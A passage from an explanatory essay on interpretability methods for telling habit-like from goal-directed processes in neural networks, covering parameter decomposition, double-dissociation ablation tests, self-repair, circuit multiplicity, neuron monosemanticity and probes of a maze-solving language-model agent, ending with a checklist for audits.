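One study, *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* (2025), does link modules to a type of processing. It identifies a few "cognitive experts" associated with deliberation in reasoning models. Steering them reduced both overthinking and underthinking, and the same experts worked across several scientific subjects. These experts are more relevant to the distinction between habits and goals than an expert in mathematics is, but a model can also write a long deliberation out of routine, as the puzzle model that persisted with the Tower of Hanoi did.

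### Splitting the weights of a finished network

Parameter decomposition needs neither special training of the original network nor labels. It writes a matrix of weights W as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each part measures how much of one direction v is present in its input and adds that much of another direction u to the output. The same matrix can be split in many ways. Suppose a matrix turns (x, y) into (2x, 3y). It can be split into one part that produces (2x, 0) and another that produces (0, 3y). The network then needs only the first part when y is 0, and only the second when x is 0. The matrix can also be split into parts that produce (2x + 3y, 0) and (−3y, 3y), but then the network needs both parts when x is 0. Parameter decomposition favors the first split because it uses fewer parts per input.

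The method also has to check which parts are needed to process an input. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as needed. Parts are unnecessary only if removing any combination of them leaves the output the same.

Two versions of the method appeared in 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition used gradients to estimate each part's contribution. Each part was as large as the whole network, so the method required a lot of compute. Stochastic parameter decomposition introduced the small parts shown above. It trains a second network to predict which parts matter for each input, then removes random amounts of the others and checks that the output stays the same.

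In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added a search for the most damaging combination of removals and, for the first time, split a whole four-layer language model, apart from the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. They found 9,972 active parts, and an average token used about 205 of them. Running the model on only the parts marked as needed raised its prediction error from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The split model withstood the removals found by a short search fairly well, but those found by a search eight times longer made its output almost unrecognisable.

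Other researchers have reached larger models by attempting less:

| Model | What they split | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Four layers, 67 million parameters | Nearly the whole network | Bushnaq and colleagues |
| 12 layers, 85 million parameters without embeddings | Parts used on two chosen prompts | Vigouroux and Sharkey |
| GPT-2 small | All 72 weight matrices in its layers | Cao and colleagues |
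| Gemma 2 2B | One weight matrix | Cao and colleagues |
| Qwen-3 8B | One weight matrix | Cao and colleagues |

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each part of a model's weights to a feature of the model's activity and train the part to reproduce the output of its own weight matrix. They leave out the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that unnecessary parts be removable in any combination, so their larger splits support a weaker claim. A language model that saw examples of text on which one part of Qwen-3 8B was active picked out an intruder example from another part 57% of the time, against 20% by chance. For parts found with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, it did so 22% of the time.

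In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) looked only for the parts that their 12-layer model uses to complete two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Deleting a few parts removed either completion and barely affected other text. Swapping the output directions of two pairs of parts made the model write "import numpy as pd".

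Such a part resembles a habit because a familiar cue triggers a learned response, and researchers can remove the part on its own. But nobody tested whether the response would persist if the model were told to use a different abbreviation. Most of the parts these teams describe are similarly narrow. One is active on indentation in web style sheets but not in Python, and another is active on the names of news organisations. A planner would presumably consist of many such parts, which researchers would still have to group.

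Decomposition could also miss a habit. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that when a network has two mechanisms for the same task, the method may keep one and treat the other as unnecessary. This could happen with a habit and a planner, which usually select the same action until an outcome loses its value. To find both, researchers would have to include inputs for which the two select different actions.

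### A training signal for habits and goals

Training a network to keep habit-like and goal-directed processes apart also requires a training signal that depends on whether the outcome still has its usual value. Labels based on the subject, the destination or the direction of movement can't separate the two processes, because a habit and a plan can share all of these.

An agent might be trained in a maze whose left exit normally gives more reward than its right exit. Designers could divide its network into two regions and give only the second a separate input with each exit's current value. In most episodes, the exits have their usual values, and gradient routing updates only the first region. In the rest, the left exit is worthless from the start, and only the second region is updated. The first region can then learn to go left but can't adjust when the values change, while the second has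 to use the values it receives.

None of these studies has tried this, and it might fail. The second region could memorise "go right when left is worthless", which involves no planning. To prevent that, the designers would have to vary the layouts and values so much that memorised rules no longer worked. Absorption could also keep the habit from forming in the first region, because if the second region already chooses correctly in ordinary episodes, it leaves little error for the first to learn from. Switching the second region off in some ordinary episodes would give the first region more error to learn from.

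The designers would also need to train a gate to choose between the two regions. In the diamond experiment, the gate learned from the square the agent had reached. Here it would have to learn when the usual response is good enough. If it were trained mostly on ordinary episodes, it might favour the first region even after the left exit had lost its value.

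## How to test whether two located processes are separate

Researchers need an experiment whose result depends on which part of a network sustains an action, whether the parts were designed in advance or found afterwards. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose one for an agent that keeps working for a worthless outcome, but they have not yet run it.

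One example is compulsivity, in which a person repeats an action despite its unwanted consequences. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned the rewarded responses as well as healthy participants did but knew less about which outcome each response earned. After hearing that some outcomes had become worthless, the patients were more likely than healthy participants to keep responding for them. This could come from excess habit, where the link from a cue to a response is strong enough to override the person's goals, or from weak goal-directed control, where the person has poor knowledge of what each response earns.

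In the proposed experiment, an agent learns by reward to respond to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains at length. The researchers then make an outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting the reward to zero in a separate phase, and test both copies without feedback. The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | Excess habit | Weak goal-directed control |
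|---|---|---|
| Brief or long training | The agent persists only after long training | The agent persists after either |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Intact | Impaired |
| Silencing the pathway from cue to response | The agent stops working for the worthless outcome | The agent persists |

Suppose an overtrained agent responds to 85% of the cues for a worthless outcome and 90% of the cues for an outcome it still wants. If silencing the pathway lowers the first figure to 20% and the second only to 85%, the pathway was sustaining a habit. If both fall to about 25%, the silencing has probably just made the agent respond less in general. If neither changes much, goal-directed control may be weak, or the researchers may have silenced the wrong pathway.

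For language models, Schulz and Scheuber give the silencing test the most weight. A model's training text describes habits, so the model could persist after long training by imitating that text. They would therefore ask language models from other developers to forecast the results of the first two tests, and would not count any result that was correctly forecast. Silencing changes the network but not its input, so imitating familiar text can't explain the difference silencing makes.

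Long training may also fail to produce a habit. Schulz and Scheuber cite five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to create habits in healthy people by overtraining. A more basic problem is that the design works only if researchers can already tell the cue-to-response pathway from the goal-directed one. Schulz and Scheuber note that current architectures rarely allow this, so researchers would first have to show that their two candidates are separate.

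### A double dissociation in numbers

Suppose researchers think that component A plans and component B holds habits. They choose a changed-goal test, in which the agent must pursue a goal other than its usual one, and a rehearsed task, which it has practised many times. The scores here are invented and out of 100.

| | Changed-goal test | Rehearsed task |
|---|---|---|
| Intact agent | 80 | 90 |
| A silenced | 35 | 86 |
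| B silenced | 76 | 40 |

Silencing A costs 45 points on the changed-goal test and 4 on the rehearsed task. Silencing B costs 4 and 50. The interaction measures how far the damage depends on the pairing of component and task:

(45 − 4) − (4 − 50) = 87

Other arrangements produce different patterns:

| Arrangement | Points lost with A silenced (changed goal, rehearsed) | Points lost with B silenced (changed goal, rehearsed) | Interaction |
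|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate processes | 45, 4 | 4, 50 | 87 |
| General damage | 40, 40 | 30, 30 | 0 |
| General damage, with a fragile changed-goal test | 60, 10 | 30, 5 | 25 |
| A has a backup | 5, 4 | 4, 50 | 47 |

General damage can produce a positive interaction if one test is more fragile than the other, so a positive interaction isn't enough to show that A and B are separate. Silencing A also has to do more harm on one test, and silencing B more harm on the other.

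In the last row, A looks unimportant because another component, C, takes over its work. Silencing C alone might lower the score on the changed-goal test by 3 points, while silencing A and C together lowers it by 45. The separate losses add up to only 8 points, so the much larger joint loss shows that C can compensate for A.

The rehearsed task also has to be one that the planner can't easily take over, for example because the agent has too little time to search. Otherwise, a planner that still works when B is silent might do the task by itself, so the score would hardly fall and the habit would seem not to exist.

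Even the ideal table does not prove that A plans. A might only carry the new goal from the input to the rest of the network. Silencing it would then make the agent fail the changed-goal test but still perform the rehearsed task, even if the agent never compares consequences. Researchers would still have to change what the agent predicts about its options and see whether its choice changes. The Sokoban ablations did not produce such a table, since they measured only the share of levels solved.

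### A goal in more than one place

Backups make it hard to test whether two processes are separate. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Using three distances in the maze, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

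Mini and colleagues treat the corner as a second goal. Going there looks like a habit because the reward used to be there, but each maze requires a different series of moves to reach it, so the agent can't just be repeating a practised route.

Of 128 channels about halfway through the network, 11 tracked the cheese. Across 200 mazes, replacing the activity of these 11 channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's preferred move at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of cases. Activity from a different maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%, so the channels also carry a little other information.

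The team could also often redirect the agent towards a chosen part of the maze by raising the matching number in one channel, one of 32,768 numbers at that point in the network. Across the squares of small mazes, the average probability of each step towards the chosen square was 0.647 with this edit and 0.695 when the team edited all 11 channels. Over ten steps, those probabilities multiply to about 1.3% and 2.6%. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit.

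Mini and colleagues conclude that parts of the network they did not find also track the cheese. The hand-made edits were cruder than the activity that real cheese produces, which might explain some of the gap. But if they are right, an auditor could silence all 11 channels, see the agent still walk to the cheese, and mistake the remaining goal-directed behaviour for a habit.

### Damage that hides itself

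Removing part of a language model often impairs it less than expected. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for individual attention heads on ordinary text, though it was incomplete and varied a lot from head to head.

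It is natural to imagine a spare part that switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that something simpler happens. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct answer. Many later components opposed those neurons all the time, even in the undamaged model. A component's contribution E to the correct answer followed a straight line:

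E = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core neurons' signal, which is 1 normally, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" and γ are fixed for each component, except that "own" differs slightly between true and false statements. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight.

For example, suppose the core adds 5 units to the correct answer and a counterweight with γ = −2 subtracts 2, for a total of 3. When researchers remove the core's signal, the counterweight stops subtracting, and the total falls to 0. The loss is 3, although the core was contributing 5, because the counterweight's effect disappeared too. This smaller loss makes it look as if the network repaired part of the damage, even though no component switched on to compensate.

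The line fitted 68 of the 81 later components that the core could affect, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights were visibly linked to words like "true" and "false", so this ratio may not hold for the rest of the network. They also studied mainly one task with a one-word answer, so real backups may exist elsewhere. An auditor can check for these by weakening a component in stages. A counterweight's contribution changes steadily from the start, while a backup should do little until the loss is large enough.

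The λ scale also shows why setting a component to zero can mislead. Suppose a neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement (λ = 1) and 4 on its false counterpart (λ = −1). The neutral value is 5, halfway between them (λ = 0). An activity of zero corresponds to λ = −5, so zeroing the neuron on the true statement reverses its signal and makes it five times as strong, rather than removing it. Replacing the activity with an average is better, though even the average can be far from neutral for a particular pair of statements.

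Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push activity outside its natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways that are normally dormant. In the worked example, the drop from 80 to 35 might come from such a pathway and have nothing to do with planning. Activity copied from another natural run is a useful comparison. Interventions can also be trained to stay closer to natural activity, as Grant, Han and colleagues did.

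### Many circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often support a claim about a circuit by showing that it reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the network is turned off. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how much this evidence narrows down the possible circuits. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

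Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each did the whole job perfectly. On average, there were about 536 ways to label each circuit's neurons with logical operations that fitted their activity. For instance, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check, for each input, whether it is 1 while the other is 0. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

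No network had exactly one explanation, and the number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median network had 38 labelled circuits with two neurons in each hidden layer, and 910,000 with five.

The number of valid explanations may be partly because "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so the behaviour barely constrains the explanation. Networks that had to learn up to four logical tasks at once allowed fewer explanations. However, in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, even if others would do as well.

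That reply is only partly reassuring for an audit, because circuits that explain the ordinary behaviour equally well may differ in the actions they predict once the goal changes. The auditor should compare these circuits on inputs where a habit and a planner would lead to different actions.

### Whether single neurons mix concepts

The result of silencing a unit is easy to interpret only if the unit does one thing. For years, many researchers thought single neurons were a poor choice for this reason. Anthropic (2023) described neurons as responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons because it has more concepts than neurons. This problem was a major reason for training sparse autoencoders.

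In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, seems to respond to pointed, V-shaped contours, which also occur in fox faces and some flames. A neuron "pole" is one sign of the neuron's activity, positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but calls the essay a working hypothesis.

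Other studies from 2026 support the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote one of the Gospels. Its inputs seem unrelated, but its output is the same. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

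Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a further worry that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete understanding of it, because neurons may act differently in combination.

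The progress is also hard to measure. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that comparing 1.7% with 90% is not like-for-like.

Researchers also disagree about scale. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, found that a model could process each token almost normally with a small share of its neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported similar measurements on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. An auditor of a large model may therefore have clearer parts to work with but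 many more of them.

The evidence suggests that neurons are more useful than most researchers thought, but a neuron with one meaning can still serve two processes. A neuron that means "left" could be active because the agent always goes left here or because it has worked out that the food is on the left. Neurons with single meanings would make it easier to tell what a component represents, but finding out which process uses it would still require a changed-goal test.

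Examining neurons can also show when a process that seems to have been removed has only been blocked. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge. Most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it. An attempt to delete a habit could likewise stop the response from appearing in tests while leaving the habit in the weights.

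### Behaviour and probes in one agent

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, received a maze as text and had to reach a goal one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference to its performance, so it was not relying on a preferred direction.

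When a door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. After the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

The detours look habit-like, and Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of its training. The preference between equal routes is weaker evidence, since taking the key there doesn't lengthen the route. Neither test is a full devaluation, because the prompt still explained that keys open doors. A stricter version would tell the agent that keys are worthless, check that it understood, and see whether the detours continued.

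The behavioural tests can't show whether the agent makes a wrong move because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it has an inaccurate representation of the maze. The team therefore trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's activity, recorded before the model began writing its reasoning. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions.

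On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the map the probe reconstructed, compared with about 87% in the real maze. If the agent were acting on the reconstructed map, one would expect that map to predict its moves better than the real maze does. However, 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal in the real maze were optimal on the reconstructed map, so the agent may have been heading for the goal with a mistaken picture of where things were. Some of these matches could also be coincidence, because several moves are often equally good. Comparing the same moves with maps from unrelated mazes would show how many.

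The probes also predicted the next move more accurately after reasoning (66.5%) than before it (41.5%), while their accuracy at decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%.

Finally, the team copied activity from a maze in which the agent or the goal was in a different position, so that a different move was correct. Patching a single layer changed none of the 456 moves. Patching all layers at once changed moves, but only when applied at the tokens describing the maze or at the last token before the answer. In a control where both mazes required the same move, all 144 moves stayed the same.

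A probe can read the map from a single layer, but replacing that layer's activity doesn't redirect the agent, perhaps because the other layers still represent the original maze. Replacing the activity in every layer is close to giving the model a different maze, so it doesn't locate anything. The probe result alone would have made the case look much stronger, just as a decodable answer can look like a decision when it isn't one.

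### What an audit should report

An audit that claims to have separated a habit from a planner should report, in this order:

1. The action and the outcome it studied, how it made the outcome worthless, and the evidence that the agent registered the change.
2. The intact agent's scores on the changed-goal test and the rehearsed task, after both brief and long training if possible.
3. How the researchers found each component, and whether they tested it on different examples from those they used to find it.
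4. What they did to each component and how strongly, including whether the resulting activity stayed within its natural range.
5. All the scores behind the double dissociation, with their uncertainty. The interaction alone can hide a fragile test.
6. The controls. These should include random components of the same size, random changes of the same strength, and unrelated abilities that ought to survive.
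7. The effect of silencing suspected backups together with each component, and of weakening the component in stages.
8. Other circuits that explain the ordinary behaviour equally well, and what each predicts when the goal changes.
9. Which process controls the action when the two disagree, since a network can find a good move and still override it, as the chess network does.
10. Every intervention that failed, with the number of attempts. Without the 456 unsuccessful patches, a reader of the maze study could easily assume that the map at one layer controls the agent.
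11. The share of behaviour that the explanation leaves unexplained, next to the share that a simpler explanation leaves. In the maze study, the reconstructed map fails to account for 17.5% of the agent's moves, while the real maze fails to account for only about 13%.
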